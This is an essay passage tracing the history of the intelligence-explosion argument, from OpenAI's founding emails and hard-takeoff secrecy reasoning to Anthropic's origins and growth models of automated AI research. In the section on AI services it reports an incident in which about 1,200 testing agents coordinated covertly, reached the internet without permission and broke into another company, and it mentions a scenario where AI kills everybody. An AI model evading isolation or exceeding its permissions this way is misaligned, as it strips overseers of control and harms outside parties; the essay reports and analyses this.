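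In the email, Altman still promised to support regulation, but he now treated it as secondary. In June he told Musk he wanted to wait until the laboratory was under way before releasing a letter about it. He also set out a mission, to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement", and Musk agreed to everything.

Cade in 1966 and Vinge in 1993 had already claimed that nobody can stop AI, though anyone could reach the same idea by watching two companies compete. Vinge had used the claim to argue that a ban would fail, and Altman took it as a reason to build AI himself.

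Musk gave his reasons in an email of November 2015, which The Verge summarises in *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). He wanted to call the laboratory Freemind, in contrast to DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". He also wrote that if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term existential threat, "then action should follow belief".

Musk gave a simpler explanation in court in April 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports his testimony that OpenAI exists because Google's Larry Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over future digital life. Musk was recalling these events years later, while seeking more than $150 billion, and his account omits that Altman had proposed the laboratory. Still, emails from the time confirm that Musk feared Google. According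 to AIChief, Brockman testified that the first thing he remembered Musk asking at an early dinner was whether Demis Hassabis was evil.

In their emails, OpenAI's founders worried more often that the wrong person would control a superintelligent machine than that nobody could, which was Bostrom's main fear. In September 2017 Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Musk that the goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship" and that his terms could make him the dictator.

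The fear that one company could use AI to gain absolute power differs substantially from the earlier fear of the machine itself. It still relies on something like an intelligence explosion, because a company can gain that power only if its lead grows faster than rivals can copy its work. But giving everyone an AI, which helps if the danger is a dictator, makes matters worse if the danger is the machine, unless somebody has first worked out how to control it.

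### An hour of email about hard takeoff

OpenAI was announced on 11 December 2015. Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that everything the group developed would be available to everyone, and that many AIs would keep a bad one in check, much as the good majority of people protects against the few who are bad. Six days after the announcement, a blogger who writes as Scott Alexander published a long objection, *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), on the blog Slate Star Codex.

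Alexander imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who does not. Dr. Amoral has the advantage because skipping the tests saves years. Dr. Good can win only by knowing more, and publishing everything gives that knowledge away. Dr. Good's name is also a joke about I. J. Good, since Alexander has the character remark "back in 1963" that the human race has become redundant.

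He accepted that openness makes sense if AI improves slowly and is easy to control, since it stops one owner from gaining too much power. But he thought that in a hard takeoff, almost no time would pass between the first useful AI and the point where nobody controls AI.

His case for a hard takeoff relied little on self-improvement. He argued that evolution took some twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands to get from there to people with nuclear weapons. Once researchers had built an AI as intelligent as a cow, the rest might be a matter of simulating more neurons. This reasoning is closer to Shane Legg's Halloween scenario than to Good's argument. The example is weaker than it looks, because people got from spears to nuclear weapons largely by accumulating knowledge rather than by evolving more intelligent brains.

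On 2 January 2016, Hassabis emailed Musk to congratulate him on landing a rocket. He then asked whether Musk realised that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" for the safety problem, and said that the approach was very dangerous. He linked to Alexander's essay and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. OpenAI hid Hassabis's name when it published the exchange in 2024, but it appears in the version in Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026).

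Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues six minutes later, and Sutskever answered within the hour. He wrote that the essay was about a hard takeoff, and that if one occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware. As they neared their goal, he wrote, it would "make sense to start being less open". He said the company's name meant only that everyone would benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was still right in the short term, and possibly the medium term, because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

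With the missing steps filled in, the inference is:

1. Takeoff is hard, so whoever builds the first powerful AI leaves the others no time to respond.
2. A safe AI takes longer to build than an unsafe one.
3. Published research lets a careless group with enough computers catch up with a careful one.
4. The careless group skips the safety work and so finishes first.
5. Its unsafe AI then undergoes the hard takeoff.
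6. So a careful group should publish less as it gets closer to the goal.

Suppose, for illustration, that a careful group makes the last important discovery and then needs two years of testing. If it publishes the discovery, a careless group can switch on an unsafe machine two years before the careful group is ready. If it keeps the discovery secret and the others need three years to find it, the careful group finishes a year ahead. That year decides the outcome if takeoff lasts a month. If takeoff lasts forty years, the lead matters far less, and outsiders who can read the research have time to find faults and build defences, so secrecy gains little and may do harm.

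Sutskever discussed a hard takeoff only as a possibility and didn't say how likely he thought it was, yet he stated his conclusion without qualification. This may be defensible as a precaution, since even a modest chance of catastrophe could justify some secrecy. But the argument works only if the secret holds and the people keeping it are more careful than those they keep it from. Hassabis could have used the same argument to justify leaving AI development to DeepMind.

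Altman had allowed for limits on openness before this exchange, so it would be wrong to say that the exchange caused OpenAI's secrecy. In June 2015 he expected a continuing conversation about which work to open-source. In October he proposed a safety board as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, and in November he planned to write such a rule into the bylaws. The hard takeoff argument then gave the founders a reason to restrict openness. The emails are strong evidence that they knew the argument and accepted its conclusion, but much weaker evidence that they would have published everything without it.

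Later arguments for sharing less research omitted the premise of a hard takeoff. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for *WIRED* saying that it might be better, in the longer term, not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately, but he didn't mention takeoff. In January 2018 the researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Musk's car company Tesla, gave a purely commercial reason, that Google could copy OpenAI's published advances and use them at a larger scale. *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024), the company's answer to Musk's lawsuit, quoted Sutskever's conclusion in its main text but left out the preceding sentence about hard takeoff, so readers of that text could not tell that he had argued from the speed of an intelligence explosion.

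### The cost of computers

Hard takeoff also can't explain why OpenAI stopped being purely a nonprofit, but the cost of hardware can. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that a lack of key ideas was holding AI back, and that large computer clusters played "a less important role". By June 2017 he wrote that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. A month later he asked to expand from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, and estimated that AGI would need less than $10 billion of hardware. Donors were unlikely to provide that much.

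Sutskever did describe one process that might have no limit, in which programs compete against copies of themselves. Each improvement also makes the opponent harder to beat, so the programs have to become "more and more intelligent, without bound". Turing had suggested something similar in 1951 about machines that converse. But programs that compete this way don't design their successors, and in practice they get better at the game they are playing, which doesn't necessarily make them better at anything else.

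The founders agreed that they needed a for-profit arm but not on who should run it. Musk wanted control, the others refused, and he left the board in 2018. He later sued, accusing them of abandoning the nonprofit's mission. In May 2026 a jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The court therefore did not decide what the founders had promised.

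### Yudkowsky's influence and the crisis of 2023

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in it, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

The remark about DeepMind fits the other evidence. The remark about OpenAI is harder to judge, because Altman was recalling events from eight years earlier and was probably teasing a critic. His 2015 posts praise Bostrom but don't name Yudkowsky, and the emails in which he proposed the laboratory don't name Yudkowsky either. Still, his reference to the AI-in-a-box experiments and his thanks to Muehlhauser show that some of Yudkowsky's influence reached him, and more may have come through Bostrom's book.

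Yudkowsky did not welcome the credit. He had already written that OpenAI's launch wrecked a spirit of cooperation beginning to form among AI researchers, and that nothing else Musk did could make up for it. In March 2023, he called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. Both men could be right about the facts. Yudkowsky may well have helped create the companies he wants to stop, since people who believe a machine could transform the world may want to build one.

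In her biography of Altman, Keach Hagey describes a dinner in Los Angeles in mid-November 2023 at which Peter Thiel, who had given money to Yudkowsky's institute and to OpenAI, warned Altman that Yudkowsky had "programmed" half of OpenAI's staff to believe in the danger of AI. Altman was not impressed. OpenAI's board dismissed him a few days later, on 17 November.

The causes of the dismissal are disputed, though the timing makes the warning look prophetic. The board said that Altman had not been consistently candid with it. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced him, denied that the board had removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. In 2024 a law firm that reviewed the dismissal attributed it to a breakdown of trust and ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, a director who had voted to remove Altman, said that he had withheld information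 from the board and given it some inaccurate information about safety procedures. Sutskever, who had also voted to remove him, later testified in the Musk case about a long memo in which he accused Altman of lying and setting executives against one another.

These accounts suggest that the board acted more out of distrust of Altman than fear of an imminent intelligence explosion. The two motives are related, because directors who think a technology could kill everyone have more reason to insist on honest reports about it. Toner and another director, Tasha McCauley, also had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers and treats AI as a major risk. But nearly all the staff threatened to leave unless Altman came back, and he returned within five days. It therefore seems unlikely that as many as half of them put Yudkowsky's worries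 first, even allowing for the money they stood to lose.

Thiel still thought the movement was strong in 2024. He said in a podcast that year, transcribed in *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024), that he didn't like the effective altruists but thought "they are winning the arguments", and he expected heavy regulation. Altman, by contrast, had changed his view by July 2026, when he announced that "we are now, like, in the singularity" and said this didn't mean the end of the world. According to Fortune (2026), he recalled talking about superintelligence with colleagues over lunch a decade earlier without expecting to see it.

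### How Anthropic began

Dario Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic the next year with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. He had been connected to concerns about superintelligence since at least early 2015, when Altman thanked him "especially" for reading drafts of the posts on machine intelligence.

In 2016 Dario Amodei was first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, written with Chris Olah, another future founder of Anthropic, and others. Its main example is a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to, or cover up a mess instead of removing it. *Concrete Problems* mentions scenarios like Bostrom's but argues that people can study accidents productively without invoking them. Amodei was in contact with believers in an intelligence explosion at the time, but the way he wrote about safety didn't depend on one.

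The ties to effective altruism are also well documented. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* drew on Bostrom's book to explain how people might lose control of AI. Open Philanthropy, a funder that grew out of GiveWell and was run by Karnofsky, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Its notice of the grant disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei and was engaged to Daniela. That September, Altman told a colleague that Karnofsky was "irked by the move to for-profit" and might offer more money if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit, according to an email that The Verge lists among the trial exhibits.

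Several of Anthropic's early investors also had connections to effective altruism, including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had also funded Yudkowsky's institute, and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in 2022. The founders have since distanced themselves from the movement, and Daniela Amodei said in 2025 that she didn't identify with the label. The founders' ties to the movement through friendships, a marriage and funding don't establish that they expected an intelligence explosion, since an effective altruist can worry about AI for other reasons.

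Accounts of why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI vary. The best evidence from the time is OpenAI's December 2020 announcement, which said that their new project would probably focus less on products and more on research. Some reports blamed OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft. Dario Amodei has denied this and said that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive when you could pursue your own with people you trust. Both sides had good reason to be polite in 2020, and Anthropic has since had an incentive to stress its differences from OpenAI, now a competitor.

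There is another explanation, which has little to do with Good's argument. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They measured a model's loss, which is how badly it predicts the next piece of text, and found that it falls smoothly as developers use more computing power. When model size and data grow to match, loss is roughly proportional to

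(computing power)^(−0.05).

Ten times as much computing power therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. A hundred times as much cuts it by about 21%. As the loss fell, the larger models also acquired useful abilities, and the trend showed no sign of stopping over a very wide range. Kaplan, McCandlish, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who all worked on the paper, later co-founded Anthropic.

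In this account, AI improves predictably as people buy more computers, without any machine having to design a better one. Someone who believed the scaling results could conclude that very capable AI was coming soon, that it would cost a great deal and that safety researchers would need large models to study. Each of these conclusions was a reason to start a well-funded company, whether or not that person expected an intelligence explosion.

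Amodei told *Fortune* in 2023 that his group at OpenAI had believed that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that scaling was not enough without work on safety. This is a later recollection, but it fits what the group did. They could have pursued scaling alone at OpenAI, which was already doing it, or safety alone more cheaply at a university or a small nonprofit, so the two beliefs together explain a new company better than either does alone. A falling-out with Altman would also explain it, and the public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

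### One argument for building and for not building

Yudkowsky, Altman and the founders of Anthropic all thought that superhuman AI could be catastrophic and that it mattered a great deal who built it and how. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should build it yet, while the others decided they should be among the first to build it. The same argument can lead to either conclusion, depending on what else a person believes.

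Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 50% if a careless group builds the machine first and 20% if a careful one does. Suppose also that a careful group that joins the race has a 30% chance of winning it.

| Choice | Further assumption | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | The careless group certainly builds it | 50% |
| Join | The race is otherwise unchanged | 41% |
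| Join | More competition adds 10 points to both risks | 51% |
| Stay out | There is a 20% chance that governments stop everyone | 40% |

In the first two rows, joining is clearly right, and this was roughly Altman's reasoning in May 2015. But joining becomes the worse choice if it makes everyone hurry, or if staying out would have preserved a fair chance that everyone would stop. Yudkowsky would also reject the 20% figure. He thinks that with current methods the careful group would almost certainly fail too, so joining would gain nothing even if it didn't make the race worse.

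A person's decision to build AI is poor evidence of whether they accept the intelligence explosion argument. It is better evidence of whether they think anyone can stop the race and how much they trust themselves compared with their rivals. It is especially easy to trust oneself more than a rival. One of DeepMind's founders worried about extinction, but Musk and Altman saw the company as the danger and started OpenAI. Five years later, a group at OpenAI decided that it could do the job better and started Anthropic. In 2023, Musk started xAI.

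## From a self-rewriting machine to automated research

While people were founding companies partly because of the intelligence explosion argument, the kind of machine it described changed. Yudkowsky's seed AI was one program that edited its own code. In most recent versions, thousands or millions of copies of an AI system do the work of a whole laboratory. They suggest ideas, write code, run experiments and train a successor, whose copies then take over.

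The shift from a self-rewriting machine to automated research is the largest change in the argument's history. It made the argument easier to believe, because a program no longer has to understand its own design, which Yudkowsky had expected to be the main bottleneck. It also made the argument partly testable, because economists have long records of what happens when an industry hires more researchers, while nobody knows how hard it is for a mind to rewrite itself.

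### The debate of 2008

Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed their 1998 quarrel in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) is a free e-book of the posts, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. LessWrong's guide to the book also lists a live debate between the two in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm.

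Yudkowsky and Hanson called a sudden local explosion "foom". Yudkowsky thought that a single project, perhaps a few people with a program in a basement, could overtake the rest of the world within weeks or even hours. Hanson expected "a gradual affair, like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolutions", as Scott Alexander puts it in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, with many people improving many technologies and building on each other's work.

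"Gradual" is a slightly misleading word for this. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) cites a forecast by Hanson in which the world economy doubles every one to twelve months. Both men therefore expected very rapid change, but they disagreed about whether one project could pull ahead of everyone else.

Hanson argued from economic history. Inventors sell their improvements or fail to keep them secret, and they depend on tools that other people make. No owner of a better steam engine ever outgrew the rest of the world. Yudkowsky replied, much as he had in his post on seed AI milestones, that better steam engines had never made engineers smarter.

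Since then, several AI companies have kept pace with one another for years, and ideas have spread quickly among them, as Hanson expected. But large general-purpose models have replaced many specialised programs, which fits Yudkowsky's view of intelligence better than Hanson's picture of many separate mental tools. Neither development settles whether a company could pull ahead once its AI did all the research. A writer for Econlib agreed with Hanson that progress would be gradual and decentralised, but was surprised that he accepted superintelligence as plausible.

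### Returns on thinking

In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky tried to replace Good's "unquestionably" with something people could calculate. He called the central quantity the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra thinking ability an AI gains from the thinking it puts into improving itself.

He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942. Each fission in Fermi's pile caused an average of *k* = 1.0006 further fissions. The neutron count doubled every two minutes, growing about 16,000-fold before he shut the pile down after 28 minutes. Growth was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons are released late. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had given a *k* of 1.0006 on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

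Yudkowsky described three cases by analogy:

- If *k* is below 1, there is an "intelligence fizzle". For instance, the return might grow only as the logarithm of the effort. A thousand units of thought would then yield 6.908 units, and reinvesting those would raise the yield to 6.915.
- If *k* is slightly above 1, there is an "intelligence combustion", in which AI gradually speeds up the whole economy. He attributed roughly this view to Hanson, while noting that Hanson had not confirmed it.
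- If *k* is well above 1 and the returns come quickly, there is an intelligence explosion. The AI rewrites its software or gets hold of more computers without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

His evidence for the third case came largely from evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it, so improving a brain doesn't seem to get drastically harder. He called his summary of this argument "incredibly oversimplified". The argument also leaves open how evolutionary time compares with the research effort engineers would need.

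The paper kept the idea of a self-improving program but no longer presented it with certainty. Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down a growth curve, so that past events could prove some of the curves wrong, but he didn't have the numbers to do this himself.

### Mediocre machines and AI services

Paul Christiano, who then worked on AI safety at OpenAI, argued in February 2018 that takeoff would be gradual. He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving AI, somebody will build one that is mediocre at it and use it, so mediocre ones will have changed the world by the time the excellent one arrives.

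Christiano also proposed a test, by which a takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this slow takeoff means growth of about 19% a year, whereas the economy now grows by about 3% a year and takes more than twenty years to double.

The usual objection is that human brains differ little from those of chimpanzees, yet only people built cities. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build technology, whereas engineers select for usefulness at every stage and so capture the intermediate gains. This is a good answer for tasks where a mediocre machine is useful, but a less good one for tasks such as chip design, where a machine is worth nothing if its chips are slightly worse than those already on sale.

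Christiano still held that better AI would speed up further improvement, but dropped the claim that this would begin suddenly. Eric Drexler, whose idea of confining superhuman machines Vinge had rejected in 1993, dropped the idea of a single machine as well in a long technical report for Bostrom's institute in 2019.

Drexler pictured AI as a growing collection of services, each with a limited job and a limited time to do it. One might translate, another design a circuit, and a third test the design. Some would do AI research, so AI would still improve AI, potentially very fast. But no service would need goals beyond its task, so an intelligence explosion could happen without an agent that has lasting goals and resists being switched off.

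People might still prefer agents, because an assistant that can pursue a goal for days saves its user the trouble of combining the services. Drexler also relied on keeping tasks separate, and a recent incident shows that planned separation may not last. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) recounts how OpenAI set about 1,200 agents to do security tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The incident isn't a full test of Drexler's proposal, which called for diverse systems with narrower roles.

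### The central equation

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, turned the gradual picture into a quantitative model. His 2023 report defined takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. According to a summary in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, his median estimate was 2.9 years, with an 80% range from 0.8 to 12.5. This range is so wide that the model rules out few takeoff speeds.

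In 2025 Davidson and Daniel Eth looked more closely at what happens after AI does all the research, if the number of chips stays fixed. They adapted an equation that the economist Charles Jones had devised in 1995 for whole economies. It needs a measure of software efficiency, *S*, the amount of AI work a given computer can do. The reasoning goes like this:

1. If *S* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.
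2. Twice as many researchers multiply the pace of research by 2^*λ*. Usually *λ* is below 1, because some of them duplicate one another's work.
3. Ideas also get harder to find. After each doubling of *S*, the next improvement of the same percentage takes 2^*β* times as much work.

Putting these together,

growth rate of *S* ∝ *S*^*λ* ÷ *S*^*β* = *S*^(*λ* − *β*).

Growth keeps speeding up if *λ* is larger than *β* and slows down if it is smaller, so researchers usually quote the ratio *r* = *λ*/*β*. This is not quite the same *r* as in the toy calculation with redesigns, but the threshold is again 1. Bostrom's ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance had a similar form but no units, whereas anyone with suitable records can estimate *λ* and *β*.

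With *λ* = 1 and *r* = 1.2, *β* is 0.83 and the exponent is one sixth. Each doubling of *S* then raises the growth rate by 12%, so the next doubling takes about 11% less time. The table gives other cases, assuming the first doubling takes six months.

| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 27 years | No limit |
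| 1 | The same | 5 years | No limit |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 3.1 years | 4.6 years |
| 1.9 | 28% shorter | 1.7 years | 1.8 years |

At *r* = 1.2, infinitely many doublings fit into about nine times the length of the first. But the first ten, a thousandfold gain, still take 3.1 years, compared with 5 at a steady pace. Most of the acceleration comes near the end, where the equation is least likely to hold.

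Chan and colleagues report central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI, from a study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. They calculate that if *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would increase tenfold in about a year and a half.

The value of *r* within that range matters a great deal. With *λ* = 1 and *r* = 1.9, the pace becomes ten times as fast after *S* has improved about 130-fold. With *r* = 1.2, *S* must improve a millionfold first. An explosion at the lower value therefore requires that software have an enormous amount of room left to improve and that *r* not fall along the way. Chan and colleagues acknowledge substantial uncertainty about *r*.

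The 22 names on their paper show how far the idea has spread. They include Jack Clark of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and Yoshua Bengio, who had suspected in 2015 that AI might hit a wall of complexity. Davidson and Eth are also authors, so the paper is not an independent check on their approach.

The equation implausibly treats research as interchangeable units, so that enough weak researchers equal one great one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. The paper therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do. More copies raise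 only efficiency, so if AI can't choose promising research problems, running a million copies may not help.

### "AI 2027" and intelligence recursion

The best-known recent story of an intelligence explosion is "AI 2027", a scenario published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three others. In March 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of an AI that programs better than any person. Because of other bottlenecks, this makes its research on algorithms only about four times faster. By September, a successor is making a year's progress every week. The scenario has two endings. In one the AI kills everybody, and in the other people slow down in time.

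The team dated the milestones by estimating how long people working without AI would need to get from one to the next, then dividing by how much AI speeds up the work. If people would need five years to get from automated programming to automated research, and AI makes the work four times as fast, it takes fifteen months. The weakness is the five-year estimate, because nobody has yet gone from one to the other. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who trains language models, wrote about the "brakes on an intelligence explosion" in *State of play of AI progress* and did not expect the scenario, whose main events are still in the future, to come true.

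"AI 2027" kept Yudkowsky's expectation of a fast intelligence explosion and his fear that one project would win. It replaced the lone program with a company's AI workforce, and it adopted Christiano and Davidson's idea that AI speeds up research well before it does all of it.

A month earlier, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang had proposed the term "intelligence recursion" for AI research that runs without people, which may or may not lead to an intelligence explosion. The distinction was useful because Good had gone from the first to the second in half a sentence. They also placed the danger in relations between states. A country that saw a rival start a recursion might sabotage it before it finished, so in their account the process could cause a crisis even if the gains would have tapered off.

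It is hard to say when people no longer take part in AI research. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes joining a working group in October 2026 on the conditions under which companies should go ahead with recursive self-improvement. The members soon found that they disagreed about what it was. People might still do some of the steps, or they might only supply hardware and approve the AI's proposals. Conitzer noted that if AI-assisted research in which people still do some steps counts, recursive self-improvement seems to have started already.

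He also ran a small experiment as an ordinary user, asking an AI system to train as large a language model as it could. The system did so without further help, and when he asked for improvements, it tried various ideas with some success. It could carry out the steps of making a model, but the new model was far worse than the system itself, mainly because he had so little computing power.

### Chips, data and experiments

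Good's machine needed only to think, but an automated laboratory also has to run experiments, which require chips. Whether the need for chips stops an intelligence explosion depends on how well thinking can replace experiments.

Suppose every discovery needs one experiment, and a company's computers can run a thousand experiments a year. A million AI researchers would then make no more discoveries than a thousand would. But if researchers can get the same knowledge from smaller or cleverer experiments, adding more of them leads to more discoveries. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that an explosion requires the second case, which economists call elastic substitution between labour and computing power.

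The paper also tried to measure it, but Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). The difficulty is that nobody knows how big a useful experiment has to be. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the biggest models. But researchers can already learn something about large models from very small ones, and automated researchers might find better ways to do this.

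Cunningham and colleagues describe how an explosion could begin and then stall. If training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one a thousand times cheaper but can't help with the other, the total cost falls by just under half and then stops falling. They call this a "growth spurt". AI is likely to produce several, because it improves fastest at tasks where a computer can check the result quickly, such as making existing programs run faster.

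For the same reason, an acceleration could be narrow. AI might become extremely good at making AI training more efficient without becoming much better at running a hospital. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about data. A model can try thousands of solutions in mathematics and programming and learn from the ones that work, but in biology it may have to wait for cells to grow.

Software models usually leave out another loop, in which better AI earns money, which pays for more chips, which produce better AI. This can relieve the shortages, but building factories and power stations takes years, so an explosion that depends on them would look more like the one Hanson described than the one Yudkowsky described.

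### How fast is explosive?

Taken literally, the equation with *r* above 1 gives infinite efficiency on a particular date. The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he asked what would have to happen for growth even to head toward infinity, and found that economists' models understate what this would require.

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI research goes in rounds. Somebody designs a model, trains it and puts it to work on the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, a term he took partly from nuclear chain reactions, where Fermi's pile showed how much a delay matters.

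If a round of self-improvement never takes less than some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so ability can't become infinite by that date, however large the gains are. That could happen only if the rounds shortened fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. Rounds that each take half as long as the last would meet this condition, but rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on would not, because their sum grows without limit. If the rounds do shorten fast enough, ability becomes infinite even if each one adds only the same small amount.

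In practice the rounds will stop shortening. According to Chan and colleagues, a training run can take three months or more, and though companies can improve a model between runs, Ord expects these quicker gains to run out if nothing else changes. He therefore thinks an explosion would probably go through phases. Growth would start at today's rate, then speed up as AI took over and the rounds got shorter. It would then continue at a constant, much higher percentage rate until ability approached some ceiling. The chips, the training data or the type of algorithm might set that ceiling, possibly far below the limits of intelligence itself.

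Ord's survey also corrects the history by noting that Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, published essentially the same calculation in 1985 as Yudkowsky did in his 1996 essay, including the two years for the first doubling of computer speed. A shared round number like two years is only weak evidence that Yudkowsky borrowed the calculation, but it was at least eleven years old when Hanson criticised it.

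Ord also concludes that no measurement over a limited period can settle whether growth is heading to infinity, because that depends on the whole future course of the process. This is a problem for anyone hoping to predict an explosion. Growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, for example, is faster than exponential, but it would never reach infinity even if the pattern continued forever.

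### Objections and replies

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued against the idea of a seed AI in a 2017 essay. He claimed that intelligence is always an adaptation to some environment. A human brain in the body of an octopus would probably do badly, and a person who grows up without human company never learns to speak. He argued that improving a single brain would achieve little because most of what people can do comes from tools, books and other people.

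In a reply that MIRI published that year, Yudkowsky argued that human brains adapted to life on the savanna, yet humans can send rockets to the moon. He concluded that a mind can be good at a huge range of things its environment never prepared it for. He said he was answering only Chollet's particular arguments, not trying to prove that an explosion would happen.

Both have a point, but the change in the argument has made the exchange less important. Chollet's objection is fairly strong against one program that improves itself in isolation, but an automated laboratory already has the environment he says intelligence needs, with colleagues, tools, a library and constant tests against reality. A laboratory still can't speed up its environment at will, but models that account for limited chips and experiments now cover that part of his objection.

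The philosopher David Thorstad has concentrated on diminishing returns, arguing that good ideas get harder to find. His evidence includes a study of computer chips by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling chip density every two years took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Thorstad also argues that a claim as extraordinary as an intelligence explosion needs much better evidence than its supporters have offered.

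The reply is that every serious growth model already includes this effect, as *β*, and that it prevents an explosion only if it is strong enough to cancel out the growing workforce. Thorstad's own example shows that a steep rise in effort is compatible with an explosion. An 18-fold increase is about four doublings of the workforce, and chip density doubled about 21 times over the same period, so *r* is about 5. If every doubling of chip density had also doubled the number of chip researchers, progress would have accelerated sharply. It didn't because the researchers were people, and denser chips did not produce more of them. The calculation leaves out the rising cost of factories, and it doesn't show that AI software has the same *r*.

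Thorstad's other main worry is that doubling computing power may give much less than double the intelligence. In a post for Princeton CITP, a computer scientist made a similar argument from chess, where ever larger increases in computing power bring modest gains. If machine design is like that, intelligence would grow only slightly faster than linearly. The writer thought this very plausible and put the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion.

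Ord's discussion of measurement weakens the chess example. Chess ratings are logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying a player's odds of winning by ten. A program that gains 100 points a year is therefore improving steadily by its rating but exponentially by its odds, and neither scale is the right one for intelligence. This defeats the argument that chess shows diminishing returns, but it also makes a steep curve on a chart poor evidence of an explosion. How much faster the AI makes research is a safer measure because it has a natural unit.

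In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the science fiction writer and technology forecaster Ramez Naam (2026) accepts that AI is helping to improve AI and expects very rapid progress. But he thinks real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. He estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

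Naam links to a model by Cunningham and colleagues, but they found a much smaller gap. They measured AI ability on an index of benchmark scores compiled by the research group Epoch AI. In their model, acceleration sustains itself only if each extra point on the index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimated that each point had raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared. A ten-point gain would make research about four times as productive at 15% per point, and 2.4 times at 9%. They also found that the figure had been rising, so they did not rule out crossing the threshold soon. Chan and colleagues likewise think that newer systems are probably approaching it.

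Naam wrote that he could be wrong and that everyone needs better data. The 9% comes from engineers' reports of their own productivity, which people are not very good at judging. The 15% depends on a model that uses a single number for all of AI's abilities. Because the errors in both figures could be large, the gap between a factor of under two and a factor of five to ten is more a sign of how limited the data is than evidence about AI.

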